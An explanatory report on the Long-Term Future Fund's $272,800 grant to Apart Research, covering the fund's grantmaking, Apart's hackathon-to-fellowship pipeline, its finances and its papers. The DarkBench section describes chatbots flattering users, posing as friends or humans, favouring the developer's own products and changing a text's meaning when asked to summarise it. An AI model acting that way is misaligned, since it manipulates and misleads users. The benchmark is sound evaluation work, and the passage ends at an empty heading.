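# Long-Term Future Fund grants to Apart Research

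## What are the Long-Term Future Fund and Apart Research?

Apart Research is a non-profit that runs weekend hackathons on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It then helps the best teams turn their projects into research papers. Esben Kran co-founded it in 2022. One of its funders was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of donations that made grants to reduce catastrophic risks. Most of these grants were for AI safety. The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

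The LTFF has publicly listed only one grant to Apart Research by name, $272,800 in March 2024, and it turned down a later application. Apart reports results including more than 5,000 hackathon participants and 22 peer-reviewed papers by November 2025, but several other funders helped pay for the work.

### How the LTFF chose its grants

The LTFF started in 2017 and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The average grant was roughly $42,000, so Apart's was large for this funder. A more typical grant gives one person a stipend for a few months of study or research.

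The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) kept to small grants partly because few others made them. In its late 2024 case for continued support, it pointed out that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that some took applications only at certain times, while the LTFF took them all year. Most of its managers worked part-time and had other jobs in the field. The outgoing lead explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026) that this was deliberate, because the fund preferred the judgement of people who mostly did the kind of work it wanted to support.

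The fund's money came from individual donors and from Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, put Open Philanthropy's share at about 45% in 2022. The managers wanted to depend less on the foundation. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, for six months. In July 2023 the fund held just under $1 million, enough for about a month at that spring's rate of spending.

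The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes how the fund decided which grants to make. One fund manager, called the principal investigator, assessed each application's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold, called the funding bar. The bar had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5, but was 2.9 in 2023.

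With this kind of average, one manager's enthusiasm can get an application funded. If the bar is 2.9, scores of 5, 2 and 2 would clear it with an average of 3.0, but three scores of 2.5 would not. That fits a rule of thumb that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. The managers lean towards a grant when one of them is very excited and the others are more neutral, because they think a few big successes justify a portfolio with many failures. Their example is Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that maintains websites for people new to AI safety. The principal investigator strongly backed its request for $99,330. Two other managers who had looked closely were not convinced that it met the bar, and some managers worried that the group was spreading itself too thin. The application went to a vote and passed.

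The fund's bar for grants also depended on how much money it had. The managers raised the bar at the end of 2022, when funding for this kind of work shrank generally, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the applications that had cleared the higher bar. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had fallen back to roughly its early 2023 level by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. The same application could therefore pass one year and fail another without anyone changing their mind about it, so a rejection from the LTFF is weaker evidence against a project than it looks. Across 2022 and early 2023, the fund accepted 37.4% of applications, or half of those that passed a quick first screening.

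Outsiders learn about the fund's grantmaking mainly through payout reports, which are public lists of its grants for a period. In the report that includes Apart, Zhang and colleagues discuss seven grants at some length, giving reasons for and against them and sometimes describing the results. The other entries, including Apart's, give only the recipient, amount, month and a short statement of purpose. These statements usually come from the applicant's own form, occasionally edited by a fund manager, so they are not assessments of the grants.

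In the same eleven months, 25 recipients of grants totaling $790,251 asked the fund to leave out their names, and 13 more, who received $529,819 in total, asked it not to publish anything about their grants. A grant's absence from a payout report therefore doesn't prove that the LTFF didn't make it. Zhang grew less fond of anonymous grants over that year, suspecting that some people asked for anonymity just because having their funding source made public can be annoying, though at least one other manager disagreed.

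The LTFF is closing, and its managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back. Its outgoing lead gave several reasons: other grantmakers had moved into the field, the managers had other work that felt more valuable, and some of the grants the lead liked best created legal trouble for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor may be of limited use to an organisation like Apart, because EA Funds expects the new fund's grants to be mostly below $150,000 and thinks that larger institutions already serve established organisations well.

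### Apart's history and leadership

Apart Research announced the *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* on 12 September 2022, according to LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, an index of posts on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The announcement already used the name Alignment Jam. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) The organisers wanted to find out whether hackathons could produce real research and give people research experience, and whether the format would scale. Fifteen people submitted seven projects, according to the *Results from the language model hackathon*. Apart usually dates its hackathons from two months later. In a funding application for early 2024, it counted its events from November 2022, when the Alignment Jam (2022) gave participants 48 hours to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.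 Apart later dropped the name Alignment Jam and now calls these events research sprints.

Apart receives money through a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro Inc. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages funds for a project without charitable status. This is why the LTFF lists the Apart grant under Ashgro's name. In its May 2025 fundraiser, Apart Research budgeted $47,600 for Ashgro's accounting, legal support and non-profit status, about 5% of the $954,800 it was asking for. Ashgro has also sponsored other LTFF grantees, including Alignment Ecosystem Development.

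Kran was Apart's first director. By early 2024 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who has a doctorate in quantum optics, was co-director. In 2025, around the time of the fundraiser, Apart Research told supporters that Kran had become chairman of the board and would be interim chief executive until the board found a replacement. Kran was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. The rest of the leadership team was Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jaime Raldúa, a machine-learning engineer. By November 2025 Apart Research was calling Kran its "previous CEO", without naming a successor. It had about four full-time staff, compared with the eight budgeted for in the fundraiser.

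Apart continued to operate in 2026. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams at its April biosecurity hackathon, which it co-organised with BlueDot Impact, a provider of AI safety courses. In May, Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* invited applications to a part-time programme with Atlas Computing on making computer-written code secure. Apart has therefore outlasted the fund that supported it, though with fewer staff than it had hoped for.

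### From a weekend to a paper

For example, a software engineer in Bogotá, a few years into her career, might have read about AI safety but never worked on it. She can join a research sprint on a Friday, online or at a local site, without submitting a CV. She finds a team, they pick a question within the event's theme, and by Sunday they have run an experiment and written a short research report.

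*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety hackathon* reports that 33 people attended on the first day, 25 of whom submitted a report. Most of them, like the organiser, had never done AI safety research before.

The report is also her application for the next stage, the Studio. Apart usually invites the top 5–20% of projects into it, according to *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, the page that advertises Apart's fellowships. Apart added the Studio in late 2024, after the LTFF made its grant. Before then, the only stage after a sprint was the Fellowship.

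If her team is invited, it has about two weeks to turn the weekend's work into a polished blog post or something else that other people can use. Every member who wants to continue must fill in Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, and some teams will presumably shrink at this stage. She then spends about four weeks writing a research proposal, possibly as part of a funding application. According to Apart Research's guide for these teams, *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, the aim is to test whether a person suits AI safety research. The work is largely self-directed. Teams can book feedback sessions with Apart's staff, and participants fill in a short progress form each week.

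About 40% of Studio participants go on to the Lab Fellowship. Apart looks for proposals that suit it and for people who have enough time and work well in a remote team. If a reliable person's proposal fails, Apart may invite them to join another team. Multiplying the 40% rate by the share of sprint projects that reach the Studio suggests that between 2% and 8% of sprint projects would reach the Fellowship. This estimate is rough because it combines a rate for projects with a rate for people.

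The Fellowship lasts three to six months and takes at least ten hours a week, more when a deadline is near. A project manager keeps the team on schedule, and Apart provides computing power, research advice and help with conference travel. If all goes well, the team produces a paper for a conference or one of its workshops, with the team members as lead authors. In early 2024 Apart sought $30,000 to pay thirty fellows $1,000 each, but fellows are now unpaid by default, and Apart helps them apply for outside grants. The engineer should expect the whole process, from sprint to finished paper, to take four to eight months.

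In what Apart calls partnered fellowships, another organisation sets the research question and supplies the mentors. Some of these, including the programme with Atlas Computing, recruit people directly rather than through a hackathon.

### Why a wide entry and a narrow exit

Apart Research plans for most participants to drop out along the way. It argues that people who could do good safety research are scattered around the world and across other professions, and that credentials are a poor way to find them. A weekend requires little commitment from a participant and produces something that Apart can judge. Apart can then focus its staff time on the few projects that look strongest, while everyone else leaves with some experience and a report. Finally, Apart argues that a publication at a respected venue gives an outsider the credential that employers want.

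Apart also claims benefits besides career changes. Some participants contribute expertise and research while staying in their own field, such as biology or economics. Other organisations can use the hackathons to try out ideas or look for staff. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had participants write hundreds of test tasks, which also let it look at possible hires.

Apart runs its programmes remotely and part-time to suit the people it wants to reach. Many research fellowships expect people to move city or leave their job, which is a lot to ask of someone with an established career, whereas Apart's programmes fit around a full-time job. It is less clear how many participants are in mid-career. In a 2025 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the question *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, Kran rejected the idea that Apart was a pipeline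 for undergraduates and put mid-career technical people at 30–40% of sprint participants, while offering to double-check the figure. Apart Research reports that 74% of people in its programmes are working professionals, with a median of 4.3 years' experience, so many are still fairly early in their careers. The lack of a stipend probably also favours people who already have a salary.

The argument is weaker on what happens after selection. Apart relies mainly on project managers, with only light involvement from experts, so that it can grow without waiting for scarce senior researchers. MATS, a better-known training programme, pairs each participant with an experienced mentor. Good project management will get a paper finished, but a newcomer may still not learn that the question was dull. Apart acknowledged this risk in its application for early 2024, which listed poor selection of fellows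 among the ways it might fail, along with a lack of "research taste" (the knack of picking questions worth answering) in its participants or in Apart itself. It proposed to judge candidates during a trial phase and to get outside feedback on its choice of research. The Studio looks like a version of that trial phase, although Apart says it added the Studio for efficiency.

In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund said it would support fewer people at the very start of their careers and more who were already successful in mid-career. Its choice of whom to support was moving closer to Apart's.

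## How much did the fund give Apart, and why?

The LTFF gave Apart $272,800 in March 2024. The fund published one sentence about what the money was for and published no explanation of why it made the grant.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund's managers accepted 159 applications over those eleven months and recommended $6.29 million in total. Apart's grant was a little over 4% of that total and about seven times the average. Only one of the listed grants was larger, an anonymous $275,000 grant for a platform to study the inner workings of language models.

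### The grant in the public record

The fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023, when Apart ran its first hackathons, names neither Apart nor Kran. This doesn't rule out a grant, because some of the listed grants are anonymous and others were left out. Bergal and colleagues write that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. The fund paid out 327 grants in the period.

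Still, an early hidden grant seems unlikely. Apart has been open about its funders, including the LTFF, when asking for donations. The unreported grants averaged only about $27,000, so a hidden one would probably have been small. When Apart named some previous sponsors in its December 2023 funding application, it left out the LTFF. That is weak evidence against an early grant, because it also left out Open Philanthropy, which had certainly given it money by then.

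Zhang and colleagues list the grant in the next payout report as $272,800 to Ashgro in March 2024. The money was for salaries and operating costs, to support "AI Safety talent incubation through research sprints and fellowships".

A copy of the fund's grants database on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, instead lists a six-month grant dated October 2023, five months earlier than the payout report's date. Other entries there also have earlier dates than the payout report. Longterm Wiki (2026) dates a grant to Carson Ezell to April 2023 rather than July, and Longterm Wiki (2026) dates one to Benjamin Sturgeon to January 2023 rather than June. Perhaps the database records when an application arrived and the payout report records when the fund made the award.

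Apart's own documents make March the more likely date. When Apart Research applied to ACX Grants, a programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten, it listed the LTFF among its current applications and planned for the possibility that none of them would yield much. The ACX application links to the one from December 2023, so it was written no earlier than that, and Apart can hardly have had the LTFF's money in October. Kran later wrote that Apart received a grant from the LTFF in 2024.

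However, EA Funds' *Grants Database* labels its dates "funding dates", which doesn't fit the explanation that the listed date is an application date. The award almost certainly came in 2024, but it remains unclear why the database has an earlier date.

No later LTFF grant appears under the name of Apart or Kran. A grant to Ashgro isn't necessarily for Apart, because the fund also paid other projects through Ashgro. In April 2024, for example, it gave Ashgro $100,000 for Timaeus, a research group. Apart Research (2025) didn't list the LTFF among its funders for the twelve months before its May 2025 campaign, but mentioned it separately as an earlier supporter.

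### What the grant could pay for

In December 2023, Apart estimated that it needed $164,000 to keep going for six months. Of this, $105,000 was for salaries, $33,000 for operations and administration, and $26,000 for research costs such as computing power and conference travel.

Apart wanted another $84,000 to grow. It planned to spend $44,000 on two more staff, $10,000 on 200 hours of advice from senior researchers outside Apart, and $30,000 on the fellows' stipends.

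The full six-month plan therefore came to $248,000, and the LTFF's grant was 10% more than that. ACX Grants added $59,000, exactly what Apart had budgeted for operations and research. Together the two grants exceeded the plan by about a third. Apart had told ACX Grants that it would spend any surplus on its team and on quality, especially on hiring senior mentors.

This comparison depends on the grant period, which appears only in the database copy. If the LTFF meant the money to last a year, the grant would have covered a bit more than half of the full plan's monthly cost. Apart may also have sent the LTFF a different budget, since it probably applied before writing the December one.

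### Apart's other funders

Open Philanthropy says it made two grants totalling $130,050 for four of the early hackathons. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)* lists $89,000 but repeats the higher total in its notes, so the first grant was presumably $89,000 and the second about $41,000. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended another $161,280 for monthly hackathons, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*.

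The largest known grant was $294,000 for general support, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave Apart through the 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF recommends grants for donors such as Tallinn to make.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $130,050 | From December 2022 | Four hackathons |
| ACX Grants | $59,000 | Early 2024 | Operations and research costs |
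| LTFF | $272,800 | March 2024 | Salaries and operating costs |
| SFF | $294,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | $161,280 | January 2025 | Monthly hackathons |

Longterm Wiki (2026) dates the ACX grant 9 February 2024, but its own check could not confirm the day.

These grants add up to about $917,000, of which the LTFF gave 30%. Its real share was smaller, because the table leaves out funders whose amounts aren't public. Apart said it had raised about $680,000 in the year before its campaign from SFF, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If that figure includes the whole SFF grant and the later Open Philanthropy one, about $225,000 isn't in the table, and presumably most of that came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Including it would lower the LTFF's share to roughly a quarter.

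Apart also received money from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on new technologies, and partners such as Apollo Research sponsored individual projects for $1,000 to $20,000 each.

According to Apart Research, money for specific research projects was fairly easy to get, while general support for building up the field came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF. The LTFF's grant was general support, the scarcer kind, and could pay the staff who ran everything else.

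### What the fund's reasons may have been

What follows is inferred from the fund's explanations of other grants, which give some idea of what its managers looked for. Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they chose to explain were probably not typical.

The managers were willing to pay for training. In June 2022 the fund gave $316,000, more than Apart received, to MATS, which was then an eight-week programme called SERI MATS.

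The managers later compared another applicant, Gabriel Mukobi, with MATS graduates who were close to the funding bar. Mukobi wanted $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. They thought he was better than the typical graduate at motivating himself and finding his own research directions, but might get less relevant mentoring. They probably saw a similar trade-off in Apart's programme, which gave people a chance to show initiative but offered less expert guidance than MATS.

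The closest match to Apart's fellowship may be a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid. They had written blog posts about their research on steering language models, and the grant paid outside writers to help turn the posts into academic papers. The managers thought publication would make the field more rigorous and attract mainstream researchers. They also hoped to learn whether good blog posts could become papers without taking much of senior researchers' time. Apart was trying to do much the same with hackathon reports, which were rougher than the blog posts.

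The managers had also backed choosing people by their work. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, supported a $54,543 event for the winners of a research contest on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. She thought the case was straightforward because the winners had presumably shown they were unusually likely to contribute to the field. Apart picks its fellows in a similar way, though a weekend project is weaker evidence than winning a hard research contest.

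Apart's international reach probably also helped. The fund gave $61,460 for a training programme in Manila and $12,000 to Sturgeon for research and field-building in South Africa, including hackathons. But Apart let almost anyone take part and selected people afterwards, and the fund's managers didn't necessarily want entry to be that open. When Caleb Parikh, who later chaired the fund, assessed a workshop for mostly senior Japanese researchers, he was keen on more outreach in Asia "within ultra-high talent groups".

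The managers' doubts about Alignment Ecosystem Development could easily have applied to Apart too. Some worried that newcomers who met AI safety through the group's websites would come away unimpressed with the field. A poor hackathon carries the same risk. But the fund manager Oliver Habryka, though not especially excited about any one of the group's projects, had heard of many people benefiting from its help, and thought that good infrastructure work often does a lot of diffuse good that is hard to see. That argument could also apply to Apart, whose effects are similarly spread across many people.

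Apart's research topics may have counted slightly against it. The fund had become stricter about interpretability grants, partly because other funders and employers had moved into that area. Most of Apart's earliest papers were on interpretability, although by the end of 2023 it was also planning projects on governance, security and model evaluations.

I can't tell from this which argument persuaded the managers, or whether they agreed with one another. The fund published no scores for Apart, so I would have none to check a guess against.

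### A grant after the worst of the shortage

Apart got its money between May 2023 and March 2024, when the fund accepted 19.3% of applications, about half the rate of the previous sixteen months. But the timing within that period seems to have been good for Apart.

The LTFF raised its funding bar several times in 2023 as it ran short of cash, and the bar peaked in September. The fund lowered it after small donors gave enough to use up all of Open Philanthropy's matching money.

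In the payout report's table, the eight grants dated September 2023 total about $165,000, well under what Apart alone received. The sixteen dated March 2024 total about $1.12 million, and Apart's grant was nearly a quarter of that.

If Apart applied in October 2023, it did so near the low point in the fund's finances and got its answer after they had recovered. The managers might have liked the application just as much that autumn but been unable to pay for it.

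### The refusal before the 2025 campaign

Apart applied again, but the fund turned it down. Kran explained what happened in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, after a supporter asked why Apart suddenly needed money so badly. Apart had been confident it would get the grant because it thought it had exceeded what it promised for the previous one. According to Kran, the application was the second-highest rated of those its principal investigator handled, but the fund was short of money and had to reject it because of its size.

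Only Apart's account of this is public. It is plausible, since the LTFF mostly made small grants and had raised its bar before when money ran low. But the rating is weaker evidence than it seems, because it came from one manager, and other managers could add scores that lowered the average. Kran didn't say how many applications the investigator had handled or how much Apart had asked for.

It is also unclear why the fund didn't offer a smaller grant. Its managers were supposed to consider cost when they scored an application, so if they scored this one highly and then refused it because of its size, that suggests the fund was short of cash, or perhaps reluctant to put so much into one organisation. Apart could have used a partial grant, since its campaign soon afterwards asked donors for as little as $120,000 to keep a much smaller version of the organisation running.

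Another commenter wondered whether Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support. Apart replied that it hadn't. Apart said the foundation had made a few smaller, pivotal grants but had not funded Apart's growth, for reasons Apart found hard to work out. Kran thought Apart had been somewhat unlucky with the depth of the foundation's reviews and had missed chances to answer its doubts.

Kran also blamed some of Apart's own decisions. Apart had planned its growth by assuming that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, but the rise didn't continue in 2025. It had treated good results as a sign that the next grant would come. Kran thought Apart might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer and spend more time with funders in San Francisco and London.

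Apart's full plan in December 2023 cost about $41,000 a month, and its plan in May 2025 cost almost $80,000 a month. Because its average grant was around $40,000, the fund was unlikely to cover much of these costs for long.

### The emergency campaign

Apart's funding was due to run out in June 2025. Apart Research (2025) asked for $954,800 on Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly, to cover twelve months. Pay for eight full-time staff, at $86,400 each, made up 73% of the budget. Another $156,000 was for programme costs, about two-thirds of it for travel.

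Apart told donors that if it raised only $120,000, it would have to cut staff and all its programmes, keeping mainly its automated tools. It said it needed $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months, and $477,400 to reach the end of the year.

The campaign started slowly. An early copy of the page shows $346 from ten people, with the largest donation at $60. Manifund would not release any money until the total reached $10,000. Apart also collected donations on its own website and counted money from other sources towards its goal.

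The campaign's final total is unclear. Apart kept running, but by November 2025 it had only about half the staff in its campaign budget, which suggests that it either raised much less than the full amount or chose to spend more cautiously. Its leaders also reorganised during this period. In a reply to a donor, Apart described plans for more frequent sprints and quarterly research workshops, along with changes to its academic work.

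By November, Apart Research was asking for donations again, mostly between $1,000 and $12,500. It said it was operating at capacity and couldn't support all its qualified applicants without more money.

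## What did the hackathons and the fellowship produce?

Apart's hackathons attracted many more people after the LTFF's grant, but until 2026 they still averaged only about eleven research reports each. The fellowship roughly doubled in size during 2024. Its papers include DarkBench, which received one of the few speaking slots at a leading machine-learning conference and acknowledges LTFF funding.

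### Apart's totals

These are Apart's own cumulative counts. A dash means that Apart's update for that date gave no figure.

| Date | Sprints | Participants | Reports | Fellows | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 13 | 900+ | 168 | – | – |
| December 2023 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 | 3 |
| Late 2024 | – | – | – | – | 13 |
| May 2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | – | 105 | 22 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 22 |
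| January 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | – | – | 22 |

The first row comes from Apart Research's request for money to hire a programme manager, and the last comes from its page advertising a hackathon in Berkeley.

Apart Research's published totals are not always consistent. In November 2025 Apart said it had run five hackathons since June, but its reported total had risen by only three since May. About two months later the total was ten higher, so Apart may have started counting smaller events. The totals for fellows and papers didn't change between May and November, although Apart announced several new papers in the November update. Apart probably carried the old totals forward, in which case both November figures are too low.

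Apart doesn't define "participant", and the word seems to include people who signed up but never took part. Apart published the November 2025 total on the weekend of its largest hackathon so far. It already said that event had more than 1,000 participants, though it could hardly have known by then how many of them would do any work.

The report counts also suggest that most participants didn't submit one. Up to December 2023, Apart counted six participants for every report. Over the next two years it added about 3,750 participants but only 276 reports, or nearly 14 participants per report. Without the large November event, whose teams were still working, the ratio was about ten. Teams usually have two to four people. If the average report had three authors, the 485 reports had fewer than 1,500 authors in total, counting some people more than once.

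### One sprint up close

The Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 2026 came more than two years after the LTFF's grant, but two of its local organisers published unusually detailed accounts of it. It had 17 hubs across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. They submitted 216 reports, nearly half as many as all of Apart's earlier hackathons produced by November 2025. About 129 came from the hub cities.

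In Bogotá, 179 people applied, 33 came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. The hub could report any of these as its number of participants. It is unclear how many applicants got a place, so the fall from 179 to 33 may not mean that people lost interest. The last day, a Sunday, was also the day of a national election, but 24 people were still working and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish.

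The organiser was a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon. Of the 13 participants who answered a survey beforehand, nine had done no more than take a course or read about AI safety, and two had published something on it.

The Bogotá teams did well, winning two of the six top places and two honourable mentions. One of the mentions was for JusticIA, a test for bias in AI systems used in transitional justice, the legal process that follows a conflict. Apart reserved three of the six top places for Latin America, so the prizes slightly overstate how well the teams did. But six of Bogotá's 11 reports also ranked in the top fifth of all submissions, compared with two of New Delhi's 21.

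Mentoring may be one reason. The organiser believed Bogotá was the only hub with expert mentors available all weekend. But with 11 reports, luck could also explain a lot.

The Mexican results were weaker. AI Safety México, which ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara, registered 106 people. Of these, 65 attended, three of them online, and they submitted 19 projects. Most participants were students or early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before. Many arrived expecting to build a product. The organisers discovered this during a three-hour practice session on the first day, early enough for the mentors to steer them towards research.

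Of the 19 Mexican projects, four ranked in the top half globally, including one in the top fifth. An average group of that size would have had nine or ten in the top half. Apart still picked one of the Mexican projects for its fellowship. It was a proposal for how a middle power could regulate AI to protect its sovereignty.

Newcomers who attend can usually finish a project in a weekend, but the quality varies a lot from place to place.

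### What happened during the grant

The LTFF made its award in March 2024. The money lasted until about September if it was for six months, or until the following spring if it was for a year.

In its December 2023 application to other donors, Apart Research set two targets for the first half of 2024. It wanted 1,000 new sprint participants, in half the time the first 1,000 had taken, and 30 fellows in its spring cohorts. Apart may have promised the LTFF something different.

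Apart probably missed the first target. Between December 2023 and May 2025 it added about 2,250 participants, or roughly 800 every six months. It probably added fewer than that in the first half of 2024, because by May 2025 it was reporting more than 200 a month.

The fellowship did better. According to Apart Research, it grew from 17 fellows in the first quarter of 2024 to 35 in the third. These can't be running totals, because Apart had already had 24 fellows by the end of 2023. If they are the numbers taking part at the time, the fellowship passed 30 around the middle of the year, close to the target date. Kran's claim in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* that Apart outperformed its LTFF grant is therefore easier to believe of the fellowship than of the hackathons. Kran also wrote there that staff spent most of their working hours on the research programme, so most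 of the grant may have gone to it too.

The best-documented event of the period is the hackathon that Apart ran with METR in March 2024. Apart Research's *Research and Talent Acceleration* reports that 168 participants produced 230 ideas for tests of AI systems. They developed 108 of these into specifications and 28 into working tests. Ten participants then became fellows, and six months later they had five research projects. Two had been accepted at workshops at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, and three were unfinished.

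The hackathon took place in the month the LTFF awarded the grant, so the grant probably paid for little of it. The grant could have paid for much of the fellowship work that followed.

A team needs four to eight months to get from a sprint to a finished paper, so the rise from 13 papers in late 2024 to 22 in May 2025 is probably the best indication of what Apart produced during the grant. A few of the first 13, including the two from the METR hackathon, also date from the grant period.

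### The papers

Many of Apart's papers appeared at workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference. Workshops usually have lighter review and accept unfinished work, so a workshop paper is weaker evidence of quality than a main-conference paper. In late 2024 Apart Research reported 13 papers, but listed six main-conference papers and nine workshop acceptances. These add up to 15, perhaps because two papers had appeared at both.

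Later papers also appeared mostly at workshops. For NeurIPS in 2025, Apart Research reported one main-conference paper and four workshop papers from its own teams, plus another acceptance for a project that started at a hackathon. It separately mentioned at least four papers by former participants, which it shouldn't count as its own.

Two early papers came out in 2023, before the LTFF's grant. *Neuron to Graph*, led by the data scientist Alex Foote, began at one of Apart's interpretability hackathons and appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). To learn what a neuron, or single unit, in a language model does, researchers often read the passages that activate it most strongly, which is slow. Foote's method shortens each passage to the part that matters and swaps in other words to see which ones still activate the neuron. It then combines the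 results into a diagram of word patterns.

Researchers can also use the diagram to predict how the neuron will respond to new text, and so check whether the explanation is right. The predictions were better for neurons in a model's early layers than for neurons in later layers, which tend to respond to more complicated things. OpenAI's Superalignment team later used the method to test how simply it could explain features it had found in language models.

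The other early paper, by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues, tested whether language models understand the code they write. The researchers gave models Python code that swapped the names of two built-in functions, so that "print" did the job of "len" and vice versa. A programmer would notice and use the new names. The models mostly kept using the original ones, and in some model families the larger versions were more confident in the wrong answer. This was a useful exception, at least for the models of the time, because larger models usually do better. The paper appeared in the Findings volume of ACL, a language-processing conference. Findings papers go through the conference's review but are not part of its main programme.

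*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the paper most closely tied to the LTFF. It traces the work to Apart's sprints and thanks the fund for paying for it. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024, so at least some of them took place after the grant.

The paper is about dark patterns, design tricks that push users into things they didn't intend. It looks for six in chatbots:

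- favouring the developer's own products
- posing as a friend to keep the user coming back
- flattering the user's existing beliefs
- pretending to be human
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it

The team wrote prompts meant to provoke each behaviour and had language models generate more like them, for a total of 660. They gave these prompts to 14 models, then had three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judge every answer. Human experts reviewed samples to check the judging.

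The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of the conversations. Changing a text's meaning was the most common pattern, at 79%, and flattery was the least common, at 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%.

These rates don't show how often ordinary users meet dark patterns, because the prompts were meant to provoke such patterns. The team also couldn't test the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots. The judging was somewhat biased too, since Google's Gemini rated Gemini models more leniently for brand bias than the other two judges did.

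The abstract's claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products is also too strong, because the experiment measured what the models wrote, which can't show what anyone intended. A smaller error is that the paper's list of tested models includes Llama 3 8B, while the results have Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

Still, *DarkBench+* extended the benchmark. It was written by Liu, Jing and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at China People's Police University, outside Apart's circle. According to Apart Research, the original paper also led the EU's AI Office to invite Kran to help with tests for manipulation.

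ICLR lists the paper by Kran and colleagues as an oral, meaning the team presented it in a talk rather than only on a poster. In its May 2025 campaign, Apart Research claimed two orals at that year's conference without naming the papers, but it mentioned only one in its November update. The second may have been a workshop talk or a mistake.

Apart also wrongly describes the orals as the top 1.8% of accepted papers. According to ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025), the conference received 11,603 submissions, accepted 3,704 and chose 213 for oral presentations. The orals were therefore 1.8% of submissions but nearly 6% of accepted papers, which is still a very good result.

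One of the two workshop papers from the METR hackathon, *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, criticises the tests that Meta uses to measure the cybersecurity risks of its Llama models. It focuses on whether models write insecure code and uses a language model to help find faults in the tests. Apart Research says the team presented the criticism to Meta's staff at a conference. It is unclear whether Meta changed anything.

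### How good is the research?

Renan Araujo raised this question in 2023, after running one of Apart's hackathons for about 30 people through Condor Camp, a programme for Brazilian students. Araujo thought the event was well run but was less sure about the research, and wondered whether Apart put too much weight on publishing work that might not be very good. Araujo also thought that outside reviewers would give the teams feedback and that the prospect of a publication would motivate them.

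In the comments on Apart Research's request, Kran replied that the judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the quality, given how short the hackathons were. Kran also thought people underrated publishing as a way to train researchers, because it sets a deadline and leaves a team with code, a talk and a website as well as a paper.

I think this answers only part of Araujo's question. A report can be impressive for a weekend's work without being useful to anyone, and someone can learn a lot from working to a deadline even if their paper is forgettable. The later record is better evidence. OpenAI used *Neuron to Graph* and outside researchers extended DarkBench, which shows that Apart's programmes can produce research that other people want. But these are among the best of more than 20 papers, and neither was the work of newcomers alone. Kran was one of DarkBench's five joint first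 authors.

Apart also points to how widely others cite its research. Kran's list of citing institutions includes Google DeepMind, Ubisoft and the Space Telescope Science Institute. The list shows that the papers have reached readers at a range of institutions, although a citation can be just a passing mention.

A reviewer of an earlier funding application wondered whether it was exaggerated, and Apart Research answered that it had been careful not to overstate its case. That seems mostly fair, although its claims about ICLR were too generous. In its December 2023 application, Apart also wrote in one place that fellows had published six papers that year and in another that three had been accepted. Apart has probably undercounted its papers since 2025.

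Araujo gave Apart about $5,000 despite the doubts. Araujo didn't think the research was the main point, and liked that Apart could find promising people more cheaply than local groups could on their own.

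## What happened to participants' careers, and how much is due to the grant?

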